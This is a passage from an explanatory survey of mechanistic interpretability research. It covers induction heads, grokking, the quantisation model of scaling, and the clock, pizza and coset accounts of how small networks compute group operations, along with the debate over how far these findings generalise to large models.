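The two remaining arguments are more theoretical. One starts from the known mechanism: induction heads find a similar earlier case and reuse its outcome. This is a form of nearest-neighbour prediction, which improves as the number of earlier cases grows. Induction heads should therefore help more with later tokens than with earlier ones, and the token-loss difference measures this effect. Olsson and colleagues also see no serious alternative in two-layer attention-only models. The only other candidates are plain copying heads, which one-layer models also have without showing the large gain.

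The mechanism might also extend to abstract patterns. If earlier layers represent the English and French words for "temple" in similar ways, the same matching procedure would find one from the other. This is a hypothesis, because the researchers could not trace the circuit through MLP layers and so did not know whether the translation head works this way. The argument makes it very likely that induction heads contribute something in models of every size, but it gives no estimate of how much.

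The last argument extrapolates from small models to large ones. Small and large models all go through a phase change, form induction heads and end up with about the same token-loss difference. If large models used a different mechanism, Olsson and colleagues would expect some sign of it in the measurements, and they see none.

One answer is that the measurements may be too coarse, since the token-loss difference misses most of large models' advantage. The paper's appendix also reports that induction heads form in the last layer of the small attention-only models but mostly in the first half of the two largest models, which leaves many later layers to process their output. Full-scale models with more than 16 layers also contain a few heads that match prefixes but lower the score of the token they find. These are not induction heads by the paper's definition, and their function was unknown.

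The alternative that Olsson and colleagues find most compelling is that combinations of heads that do not perform induction also form during the phase change, and together could matter more than the induction heads. Large models have many more heads than small ones, so they have room for combinations that small models do not.

### How the authors graded the evidence

Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence separately for each type of model, and distinguished between the claim that induction heads do some of the in-context learning and the claim that they do most of it:

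| Claim | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do some of it | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The bottom-right entry is the paper's main hypothesis, and almost all the evidence for it comes from timing. For that claim in large models, the researchers rated the smeared-key experiment as weak, the three example heads as plausibility and the extrapolation as analogy. They did not rate ablation or the known mechanism for this claim. Even "medium" seems too high for the timing evidence, given how few checkpoints fall near the window.

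Popular coverage was less cautious. Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that the findings from two-layer models "carry over" to full-scale ones, and that induction heads appear to contribute to abilities including arithmetic. Olsson and colleagues describe three heads, which copy, translate and match patterns, but none that does arithmetic. Nelson Elhage, quoted in the article, is more measured, saying that an induction head does something "a little more like abstract reasoning, or implementing an algorithm".

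The induction-head circuit has become a standard example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the internal mechanisms of neural networks, uses induction heads as a case study in three chapters, including the one on how networks develop during training.

Olsson and colleagues considered grokking the closest known parallel to their phase change, because both occur during training rather than between models of different sizes. They believed theirs was the first such transition in machine learning with a mechanistic explanation, and thought the subject mattered for safety because unwanted behaviour might appear as abruptly. However, Power and colleagues' network trained on the same equations thousands of times and had memorised them long before it could solve others. The language models never trained on the same data twice, so their phase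 change did not follow a period in which they had fitted their training examples but failed on new ones.

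## Two views of how far the findings reach

Researchers disagree about how far these findings apply to other neural networks. The general view is that grokking and induction heads show how neural networks learn, and that small models are just where researchers can see this most clearly. The limited view is that the findings hold only in the settings where researchers have demonstrated them, and that applying them elsewhere requires new evidence. Few researchers fully hold either view, and several papers contain good arguments for both.

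### The same mechanism in small and large models

One argument for the general view is continuity. If the mechanism changes between small and large models, Olsson and colleagues ask, "why is there no visible sign of the change in all our measurements?" One of those measurements compared the models' overall behaviour. The researchers took each model's losses on the same 10,000 tokens at successive checkpoints and reduced each list to the two dimensions that captured most of the variation. Small and large models followed similar paths through training when plotted this way. They think the simplest explanation is that the mechanism is the same.

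If large models use the same mechanisms as small ones, researchers can learn about large models by studying small ones, which are the only models they have been able to reverse engineer completely. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small network that had grokked modular addition computes its answers. They present this as a demonstration that "it is possible to fully reverse engineer trained networks", and that doing so helps to explain what happens during training.

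### Smooth curves made of small steps

The training loss of a large model usually falls smoothly, which seems to count against the idea that networks typically learn in sudden transitions. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) proposes that the smooth curve is a sum of many small phase changes. Nanda and Lieberum trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers and split the loss into six parts, one for each digit of the answer. Each part fell abruptly at a different point in training, while the total showed only small bumps. With 15-digit numbers, they saw 16 separate drops. A large model would have far more circuits, each forming at a different time, so the bumps would average out. They label this extension to large models as speculation.

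They expect circuits to form abruptly because the parts of a circuit are of little use alone. To show this, they trained a model on random tokens in which one stretch was repeated. In this data the previous token gives no information about the next one, so a previous-token head cannot lower the loss by itself, and an induction head cannot work without one. The circuit formed anyway, and their best guess is that the random starting weights already contain weak versions of both heads. A slight improvement in one makes the other more useful, so the gradients on both grow together, and the heads change slowly at first and then rapidly.

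Nanda and Lieberum also used this idea to connect grokking with induction heads. They took four toy tasks on which the loss fell abruptly even with plentiful data, then restricted the data and added weight decay. All four then showed grokking, including the task with repeated tokens, where a two-layer attention-only model trained on 512 examples grokked the induction rule. They argue that a phase change appears as grokking when the network can memorise its training data first.

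Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, developed a mathematical version of the conjecture, which they credit as a strong influence. They wanted to explain scaling laws, the finding that average loss falls along a smooth power law as models get more weights or more data. They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible units called quanta, which a model either has or has not learned, and that models learn the most frequently used quanta first. They also assume that the frequencies follow a power law, so that the k-th most common quantum helps with a share of predictions

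pₖ ∝ k^(−(α+1))

where α is a positive constant. A model that has learned the first n quanta still does badly wherever it needs a rarer one. Adding up the frequencies of all the rarer quanta gives

loss − lowest possible loss ∝ n^(−α)

If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to the number of weights N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). If data is the limit, and every quantum needs the same minimum number of examples, the excess loss falls with the number of examples D as D^(−α/(α+1)). The model learns each quantum in one step, but the loss falls smoothly because it averages over many quanta.

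Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to check that this can happen. It had 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether the sum of a particular set of three bits was odd or even. The researchers set α to 0.4, which made the most common subtask about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency and mostly abruptly, while the average loss followed a smooth power law.

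They then looked for the same pattern in Pythia, EleutherAI's family of language models. Across the six smaller models, the loss fell with an exponent α of about 0.083, so doubling the number of weights cut the loss by about 6%. The seventh and largest model did not fit the curve. To find candidate quanta, the researchers grouped 10,000 tokens by how similar their gradients were in the smallest model, on the assumption that similar gradients indicate a shared mechanism. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a numerical sequence. The theory predicted that group sizes would fall off with an exponent of −1.08, and they measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This result is compatible with the theory, but it is a weak test because any α from about 0.04 to 0.44 would also fit.

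The general view also appears in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), which connects grokking to the shortage of high-quality human text. A common rule of thumb calls for about 20 training tokens per weight, so a model with a trillion weights would need 20 trillion tokens. They take grokking as a sign that more training steps could bring a shift "from memorization to understanding" without more data. Their graph illustrating this comes from modular addition, and they give no example of a language model that groks. The remedies they list for the shortage are more efficient architectures, more computation when the model is answering, and synthetic data, none of which depends on grokking.

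### Effects found where researchers looked for them

Supporters of the limited view point out that researchers often chose their settings because the effect appears there. Nanda and Lieberum acknowledge doing this. Their networks generalised straight away with enough data and only memorised with too little, so the two researchers searched by hand for the crossover point, which was about 700 examples for five-digit addition, and saw grokking just above it. This is a sensible way to study an effect, but it doesn't show how often the effect occurs in settings that weren't chosen to produce it.

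Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, call grokking an "edge case", a surprising observation that plays no prominent part in practical applications. They note that researchers have mostly found it on small algorithmic datasets. On other kinds of data, researchers have produced it by making the starting weights much larger than usual. Accuracy can also jump dramatically on a graph where loss looks unremarkable. Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude that explaining such a phenomenon in isolation "may be no more useful than solving a puzzle".

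Large language models also have less room to memorise their training data than the original grokking network had. In the division run, Power and colleagues' network had about 86 weights for every training equation. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, van Duijn and colleagues give almost 1,900 training tokens per weight. The small network fitted its whole training set before it generalised. A model like Llama 3 8B is unlikely to do so, though it can memorise particular passages.

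Selection is less of a problem for induction heads, because Olsson and colleagues found them in every model they examined that had more than one layer. The limited view here is about how much the heads do. The evidence for large models is mainly correlational, so something else could be the real cause of in-context learning, and the heads' importance could change with scale even if they are present at every size. Olsson and colleagues note that large models often behave very differently from small ones, and advise caution in extrapolating across many orders of magnitude.

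The quantisation model faces a similar objection, because it assumes that larger models keep the smaller models' quanta and add more. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that scaling might instead completely change what networks learn. They also found that the loss on most tokens in Pythia improved at several model sizes, and only some tokens showed a single sharp drop. They suggest that in the gradual cases several quanta contribute to the same prediction. But the quantisation model can then fit either result, by attributing sharp drops to one quantum and gradual improvement to several, so these curves do little to test it. The sharp drops might also be noise, since each model size was trained only once.

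*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) shares the theory's premise of discrete skills, but reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with the number of training steps. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) describes a simpler model that also produces abrupt learning. In that model, a network learns a skill if and only if the training data include an example of it and the network has a ready-made function for it. This shows how discrete skills can produce jumps, but the skills are built in from the start, so it is not evidence that language models' knowledge is divided this way.

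### From a toy task to a large model

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued that even a correct explanation of a toy task may be of little help with a large model. He made this argument in his Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, a series of blog posts that he discussed with Filan (2023) in a podcast interview. The series criticised mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside neural networks. The papers he criticised included work by Elhage, Olsson, Nanda and their colleagues.

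Casper's first complaint was that the papers did not explain why they had studied these tasks rather than others, so readers could not rule out that researchers had tried several and kept those that gave neat results. He also argued that the toy tasks were too easy, because a person could readily guess a possible mechanism and then check it. People use neural networks for problems whose solutions nobody can write down as a program, and a method that depends on good guesses may fail on those problems.

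Modular addition fits this description less well than Casper suggests. Nanda and Lieberum report that they had not thought of the network's algorithm before they found it in the weights. Still, recognising it took considerable mathematical knowledge, and large models may use many mechanisms that no mathematician would recognise.

Casper also warned against concluding too much from a circuit that performs a task on its own. He cited a 2020 study by Ramanujan and colleagues, who took a network with random weights and removed those that hurt its performance on a task. The remaining network could do the task, although no one had trained its weights. A researcher who isolates part of a network may therefore have selected something that can do the task alone but plays a different role in the whole. Disabling a head inside the full model, as Olsson and colleagues did in their small models, is a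 better test because the rest of the network stays in place.

Casper proposed judging explanations by whether they help people predict how a network will behave on new inputs, control it by changing its weights, or replace it with a simpler program. One reader replied that toy problems in science have often led to theories that helped with real ones. Casper agreed, but said such work should eventually produce competitive tools, and that he saw no clear trend in that direction after six years of research on circuits. Barez and colleagues cite several works from 2025 and 2026 that make similar demands, calling for falsifiable and reproducible claims in interpretability research.

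### Authors who hold parts of both views

The two views overlap. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, but they also described the most compelling alternative they could find. Nanda and Lieberum hold the general view of phase changes, which they believe are everywhere, but a limited view of grokking. They write that grokking is "probably not" relevant to large models, because these models rarely see the same data twice.

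Michaud and colleagues say their "riskiest" assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete, and that a smooth underlying process might explain scaling more simply. Jeffares and van der Schaar value phenomena such as grokking as extreme cases for testing broad theories. One study of grokking also had a practical benefit, as it led researchers to find numerical instabilities in the softmax function and develop a more stable alternative. Casper wanted exploratory work on toy models to continue, but with a smaller share of the effort. He thought the papers he criticised had made fairly compelling cases for their mechanisms. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the search for deep causal theories of neural networks, but urges researchers to study problems that matter rather than only toy ones.

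### Three claims that need different evidence

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims: that an effect exists, that it is common, and that it explains what large models can do. One repeatable experiment is enough to show that an effect exists. To show that it is common, researchers need to look for it in settings they did not choose in order to produce it. To show that it explains an ability of large models, they need to intervene in those models and measure that ability.

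| Claim | Grokking | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| The effect exists | well established | well established |
| The effect is common | disputed outside small algorithmic tasks | strong evidence in transformers with more than one layer |
| The effect explains what large models can do | little direct evidence | disputed, and dependent on the ability measured |

It is easy to move from a limited claim to a stronger one. In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues wrote that induction heads "might" account for most in-context learning in large models. By August, Nanda and Lieberum called them "the main mechanism behind how Large Language Models do in-context learning". Nanda was an author of both works, but neither contained an ablation of a large model that could justify the stronger wording. The textbook's argument about the text shortage makes a similar jump, from an effect in modular addition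 to a possible benefit for language models.

The same mistake can occur in the other direction. Even if grokking proves rare in practice, Power and colleagues could still be right about their networks, and large models could still learn through phase changes. Induction heads may likewise account for much of the token-loss difference even if they contribute little to few-shot accuracy.

Six disputed questions follow:

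1. Do networks that grok the same task all learn the same algorithm?
2. What causes the delay in grokking, and is the same cause at work in ordinary training?
3. Do language models grok?
4. When do induction heads form, and what does their formation depend on?
5. Do induction heads drive few-shot learning in larger models?
6. Are the jumps in performance really sudden, and can researchers predict them?

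## Whether grokked networks all learn the same algorithm

Analyzing one small network teaches researchers more if other networks trained on the same task work the same way. Modular addition is a good task for checking this because several groups have studied networks that learned it. Power and colleagues had seen a circle of numbers in their network, and Nanda and colleagues worked out how such a network uses it.

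### Adding numbers as angles

The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113. The model fitted the training sums within about 1,400 passes through them and solved the rest of the table after roughly 10,000.

The method it learned resembles reading a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock the hand points to 1, and nobody has to subtract 12. The network's circle has 113 numbers on it instead of 12. The network also uses several circles at once, which differ in how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. On a circle of frequency k,

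angle of a = (k × a) / 113 of a full turn

The network in the main experiment used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It computes a sum as follows:

1. The embedding converts each input into the cosine and sine of its angle on each circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the two angles added together. For angles A and B, cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
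3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute the cosine of the gap between the summed angle and the angle of c. This is 1 if the two coincide and less than 1 otherwise.
4. The network adds up these cosines over all its circles, and the answer with the highest total wins.

The second step needs multiplication, which attention can do because a head multiplies values by attention weights, and here both depend on the inputs. Two of the four heads did this multiplication, each mostly on one frequency, while the other two mainly made the embeddings larger.

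### One sum by hand

For example, 50 + 70 is 120, or 7 modulo 113. On the circle of frequency 14, 14 × 50 is 700, which leaves a remainder of 22 when divided by 113, so 50 lies at 22/113 of a turn, or about 70°. Similarly, 70 lies at 76/113 of a turn, or 242°. The two angles add up to 98/113 of a turn, or 312°. The cosine of 312° can be calculated from the cosines and sines of the two angles as 0.34 × (−0.47) − 0.94 × (−0.88) = 0.67.

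The number 7 also lies at 98/113 of a turn, because 14 × 7 = 98, so it gets a cosine of exactly 1. But 112 lies at 99/113, only three degrees further on, and gets 0.998. On this circle, numbers about eight apart nearly coincide, and the network could hardly tell 7 from 112 or 104. The other circles arrange the numbers differently and separate them:

| Frequency | Answer 7 | Answer 112 | Answer 104 |
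|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1.000 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1.000 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1.000 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The right answer gets the maximum score on every circle. A wrong answer can come close on one or two circles, but not on all five. If the circles count equally, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 104 and 23, with 2.59 each. The right answer's margin over the best wrong answer grows from 0.002 with frequency 14 alone to 2.41 with all five, which lets the network give the right answer a much higher probability without very large weights.

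### Checking the algorithm against the network

Nanda and colleagues first looked for the circles in the weights. A Fourier transform splits any pattern over the 113 numbers into waves of 56 different frequencies. The embedding contained noticeable amounts of only six, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies, reproduced the weights that lead from the neurons to the answers with an error of under 0.55%.

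The neurons also behaved as the algorithm requires, with 433 of the 512 following a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. A weighted sum of five cosines, one per circle, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

Even a close description of the weights could miss what the network depends on, so the researchers also removed parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores clearly raised the loss. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. Blocking the ten patterns between the neurons and the answers raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing uniformly among the 113 options.

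### Three stages of training

Once they knew which frequencies the finished network used, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier checkpoints and see how far the circuit had developed. They defined two measures for this:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output scores. It shows how well the generalising circuit works on its own.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples when only the key frequencies are missing. A memorised table should be spread over all frequencies, so losing five should hardly hurt it. A network that relies on the circuit should do badly.

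Together they divide the main run into three stages:

| Stage | Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During the second stage, training and held-out loss are both flat while the network gradually moves from its memorised answers to the circuit. The rising excluded loss shows this shift, as the network does worse and worse on its training examples without the five frequencies. Held-out loss stays high because the memorised answers still interfere on new sums, and drops in the third stage, when weight decay removes those answers. The generalising circuit is largely in place before the network can use it on new examples.

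Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Researchers therefore have to understand the trained network first, and can use the measures only to explain a jump that has already happened.

### The same method with other frequencies

Nanda and colleagues repeated the main experiment with four other random seeds. All four networks added angles and went through the same three stages. Memorisation ended after about 1,400 passes in each network, but the timing of the later stages varied. The networks also used different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

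The researchers then varied the amount of training data, the number of layers and the modulus. They report that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised used "some variation" of the algorithm. This included networks trained on 60% or more of the table, which generalised at once, so networks can learn the algorithm without grokking.

However, "some variation" covers a wide range. The sum of cosines explained 99% of the variation in one network's output scores but only 64% in another's, so the networks with weaker fits may also be computing something else.

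### The clock and the pizza

Some networks could instead be using a second algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and called the method described above the "clock". They also trained a version whose attention always weighted its inputs equally. This network could not use attention to multiply, but it still solved the task, and its representations of the numbers also lay on circles.

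The network averaged the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoints lie inside the circle, and pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 5 lies towards 3 o'clock, as does the midpoint of 2 and 4. Both pairs add up to 6. The pair 7 and 11 also makes 6 modulo 12, and its midpoint lies on the same line on the far side of the centre, towards 9 o'clock. The network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. The regions around these lines look like pizza slices, hence the name.

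Finding the line requires absolute values, because the two ends of a line must count as the same. MLP neurons can easily compute these. The resulting score for an answer c on one circle, with w standing for 2πk/59, is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock's score is the second factor alone. The first factor, which comes from the distance between the midpoint and the centre, gives the pizza a weakness that the clock lacks. If the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre, whatever their sum. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers but the same midpoint. With a prime modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The network compensates by using several circles, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one may not be on another. With only one circle left, it got 32.8% of all sums right.

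Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the two algorithms apart. The score of the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the inputs in the network with fixed attention, but not in the ordinary transformer. On single circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. A moderately good fit to the clock formula is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the clock algorithm, which matters for the looser fits that Nanda and colleagues reported.

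The researchers then trained many one-layer networks with attention set somewhere between fixed and normal. Networks tended to learn the clock when they had more attention and the pizza when they had less, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the clock. Some networks may have used both algorithms, on different circles. All the networks compared had perfect held-out accuracy, so accuracy alone could not have revealed the difference.

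Many networks did neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the whole task had embeddings that formed clean circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two, three or four layers. In the others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the question of how these networks add to future work. The figures probably overstate the variety among ordinary transformers, because most of the networks had weakened attention and the strict test for circles required the four main components of the embedding to be at least 99.5% pure waves. Still, the two known algorithms have been confirmed only in the minority that passed.

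### Which features recur

Modular addition is one group operation. Another is composition in S5, the group of rearrangements of five objects, which Power and colleagues also used. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether one algorithm could explain how networks compute all such operations. They distinguish strong universality, the idea that networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, the idea that networks follow the same principles but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way.

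Their proposed algorithm replaces angles with matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. The network would look up the matrices for its two inputs, multiply them, and compare the product with the matrix of every possible answer. The clock algorithm is the special case for modular addition, where the matrices are rotations and each frequency is a different representation.

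They tested this on seven groups and two architectures, with four seeds for each combination, and concluded that all the networks used the algorithm. They found the three stages again in a network trained on S5. This extended Nanda and colleagues' result beyond modular addition.

But the networks differed in which representations they used. In 50 runs on S5 that differed only in their random seed, most networks learned two representations, and some learned more. The most common were the sign representation, which records only whether an even or odd number of swaps produces a rearrangement, and the standard representation, which uses four-by-four matrices. Three others appeared less often, and a six-dimensional one never appeared. The networks also learned their representations in different orders. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality and against the strong version.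 There was at most a loose tendency for networks to learn lower-dimensional representations, which the researchers had expected to be favored.

### Two readings of the same networks

The evidence for weak universality depends on having identified the right algorithm. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same architecture on S5 and on rearrangements of six objects, but found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are just 1 and −1.

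In their account, groups of neurons test simple facts about the answer, such as whether the combined rearrangement moves an object from place 5 to place 1. For this to happen, the first rearrangement must move the object from place 5 to some intermediate place, and the second must move it from there to place 1. In their example, a neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on where the first rearrangement sends the object, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which place the second one moves to place 1. The two numbers cancel exactly when the places match. There are 25 such facts for five objects, and together they identify the combined rearrangement.

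The set of rearrangements that share such a fact is called a coset, which gives the paper its title. In 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on six objects, over 99% of neurons showed at least some of this pattern, and most showed it almost perfectly. In 126 of the 128 S5 networks, removing the neurons without the pattern did not change accuracy.

Stander and colleagues also tested their theory by making changes to the networks that it predicted would or would not matter. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution to the neurons reduced accuracy to 0%, because the two contributions no longer cancelled, while reversing both had no effect. They then replaced the neurons' usual rule, which sets negative totals to zero, with one that makes them positive. This should help a neuron that has to distinguish zero from everything else, and the loss did fall. They argue that the matrix algorithm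 does not predict this, and that most of the evidence for that algorithm fits the coset explanation equally well.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. They proposed a more detailed account that includes both patterns. They also reran Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the coset explanation could not hold, and the results were qualitatively the same. The interventions therefore support the coset account less strongly than they first appear to.

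Wu and colleagues tested explanations more strictly by turning them into proofs. One can find a network's accuracy by trying every input, but a correct explanation should make it possible to write a program that guarantees a certain accuracy without trying them all. The more complete the explanation, the faster the program or the higher the accuracy it can guarantee. For 100 networks trained on S5, the program based on the new explanation took about a third as long as trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. For most of the rest, it guaranteed nothing. The program based on the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of the 100, although Wu and colleagues warn that the way they wrote it may have been too pessimistic.

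Many of the failures reflected real differences between networks. In some networks, a quantity that should have been the same across a group of neurons varied, and these networks had larger weights and a higher loss. Others lacked some of the neurons required for the full circuit. All 100 networks had the same architecture, task and training procedure, but Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of them. A full explanation of one trained network therefore may not apply to another, even one trained on the same task.

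### A family of solutions

Networks may still share a family of solutions even if they differ in some details. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that there could be a "periodic table" of features, with each network learning some of them. Their results are consistent with this, since every group has a fixed list of representations and the networks differed in which ones they learned.

The clock and the pizza may also be more similar than they appear. *On the geometry and topology of representations* locates the difference in what the network does with the circles after attention, and notes that earlier studies all found a separate circuit for each frequency. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both algorithms carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several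 divisors. Each circle narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, as frequency 14 did with 7, 112 and 104 in the example above, and only the right answer belongs to every set. The pizza neurons examined in that paper look almost identical to simpler neurons once the inputs are suitably reordered.

Which member of the family a network learns may not be arbitrary either. Chughtai and colleagues could not explain why their networks learned the standard representation more often than another of the same dimension. Wu and colleagues found that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and at least 100 for the other. The smaller the minimum size of the structure behind a representation's circuit, the more often networks learned that representation.

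These are good reasons to expect shared principles, and the shared description explains why both the clock and the pizza algorithms get modular sums right. But to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong, we need to know which algorithm it uses, because only the pizza algorithm is weak on inputs that lie nearly opposite each other.

### What would settle it

Part of the dispute is about how much two networks may differ and still count as using the same algorithm. Researchers would have to set this limit before comparing networks, because with a loose enough definition, almost any network that adds correctly could count as using a variation of the same algorithm.

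They could then test a proposed family on a large sample of networks that nobody had selected for clean circles, including the deeper ones that Zhong and colleagues set aside. Compact proofs would suit this test, because a high guarantee is strong evidence that an explanation is right for that particular network. If one family gave high guarantees for nearly all of the networks, the general claim would be well supported for this task. A low guarantee would be harder to interpret, since it might result from a weak proof rather than a wrong explanation.

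A harder test would be to predict a network's solution before training ends. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that the random starting weights may already favour certain features. If so, researchers should be able to predict from those weights which frequencies or representations the trained network will use. Success on group operations would not show whether networks share solutions on less tidy tasks. Chughtai and colleagues propose looking at language models next, as Olsson and colleagues did when they compared induction heads across models.

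## What causes the delay, and whether ordinary training shares the cause

During the delay in the modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues reverse engineered, the generalising circuit grew while memorised answers kept held-out accuracy low. This doesn't explain why the network memorised first, or why training later replaced the memorised answers when the network already got almost every training example right. Different researchers have attributed the delay to oversized weights, circuits that differ in how much weight they need, features that barely change at first, or rounding errors in the softmax. Each explanation implies conditions under which other networks should show a delay, so whether grokking matters for ordinary training depends partly on which explanation is right.

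### Waiting for the weights to shrink

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (*Omnigrok*, 2022) attribute the delay to the size of the weights. They trained networks at many fixed weight norms, rescaling the weights after every step, and compared the losses. Training loss was high at small norms and close to zero at all larger ones, so its curve against the norm is L-shaped. Held-out loss was low only near a critical norm and rose on both sides, so its curve is U-shaped. Above the critical norm, a network can therefore fit its training examples without generalising.

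Suppose training starts there. The network soon reaches a nearby solution that fits the training data, and the gradient of the loss almost vanishes. If weight decay is the only other influence on the weights, the wait follows from a short calculation:

1. At each step, decay multiplies the norm by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient.
2. After t steps, a norm that started at w₀ has fallen to w₀(1 − ηλ)ᵗ. When ηλ is small, this is very close to w₀e^(−ηλt).
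3. The network generalises when its norm reaches the critical value w_c. Setting w₀e^(−ηλt) equal to w_c and solving for t gives

t = ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the starting norm is three times the critical one, ln 3 is about 1.1. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 1, the wait is 1.1/0.001, or about 1,100 steps. With a coefficient of 0.01, it is about 110,000. The starting norm matters much less than the decay, since raising the ratio from 3 to 9 only doubles the wait.

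Experiments supported the prediction about weight decay. In a one-layer transformer on modular addition, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to the decay coefficient over roughly two orders of magnitude, though some random seeds consistently took longer than others. The formula also fit Manir and Rupa's perceptrons, whose mean delay fell to about a ninth when the decay was ten times larger. In the transformer, the norm rose while the network overfitted, then fell below its initial value, so w₀ is better read as the peak norm than as the initial norm.

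*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) derives upper and lower bounds on the delay that have nearly the same form. The law uses the network's norm at memorisation and its norm after generalisation. In 293 runs on small tasks, the delay scaled as predicted with weight decay, learning rate and the ratio of the two norms. Estimates of the delay from measurements at memorisation had a mean error of 34.6% over 60 seeds, so a forecast of 10,000 steps would typically miss by a few thousand.

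The experiments tested the logarithmic part of the law over only a narrow range, because the ratio of squared norms ran from 7.5 to 28.5 and its logarithm from 2.0 to 3.4. The proof also assumes that the network behaves almost linearly near the memorised solution. The condition that would guarantee this requires a width well above 2,000, but the networks had a width of 128. Truong and colleagues respond that the norm decayed almost exactly exponentially anyway. The paper is a preprint that names no journal or conference, so it has probably not been peer reviewed.

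### Creating and removing the delay

If oversized weights cause the delay, enlarging the starting weights should produce it on other kinds of data. Liu and colleagues produced the delay this way on handwritten digits (MNIST), film reviews (IMDb) and small molecules (QM9). They also used far fewer training examples than usual, because their measurements showed that training and held-out loss diverge mainly when data are scarce.

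| Data | Task | Training examples | Starting weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | recognise a digit | 1,000 of 60,000 | enlarged | fitted quickly, generalised much later |
| IMDb | tell positive from negative reviews | 1,000 | 6 times the standard size | fitted within 100 steps, began to generalise around step 1,000 |
| QM9 | predict how easily an electric field distorts a molecule | 200 | 3 times the standard size | held-out loss fell sharply around step 10,000 |

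The delay on film reviews was short and ended gradually. With standard starting weights, neither the reviews nor the molecules showed grokking. With plenty of data, the training and held-out losses on both datasets had similar U shapes, so enlarging the weights could not have separated the two losses. These experiments show that grokking can occur outside arithmetic, but that it does not occur on these datasets with the usual settings.

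Liu and colleagues also removed the delay in modular addition, where it normally occurs. They started a transformer with weights 0.8 times the standard size and held the weight norm constant. Training and held-out accuracy then rose almost together.

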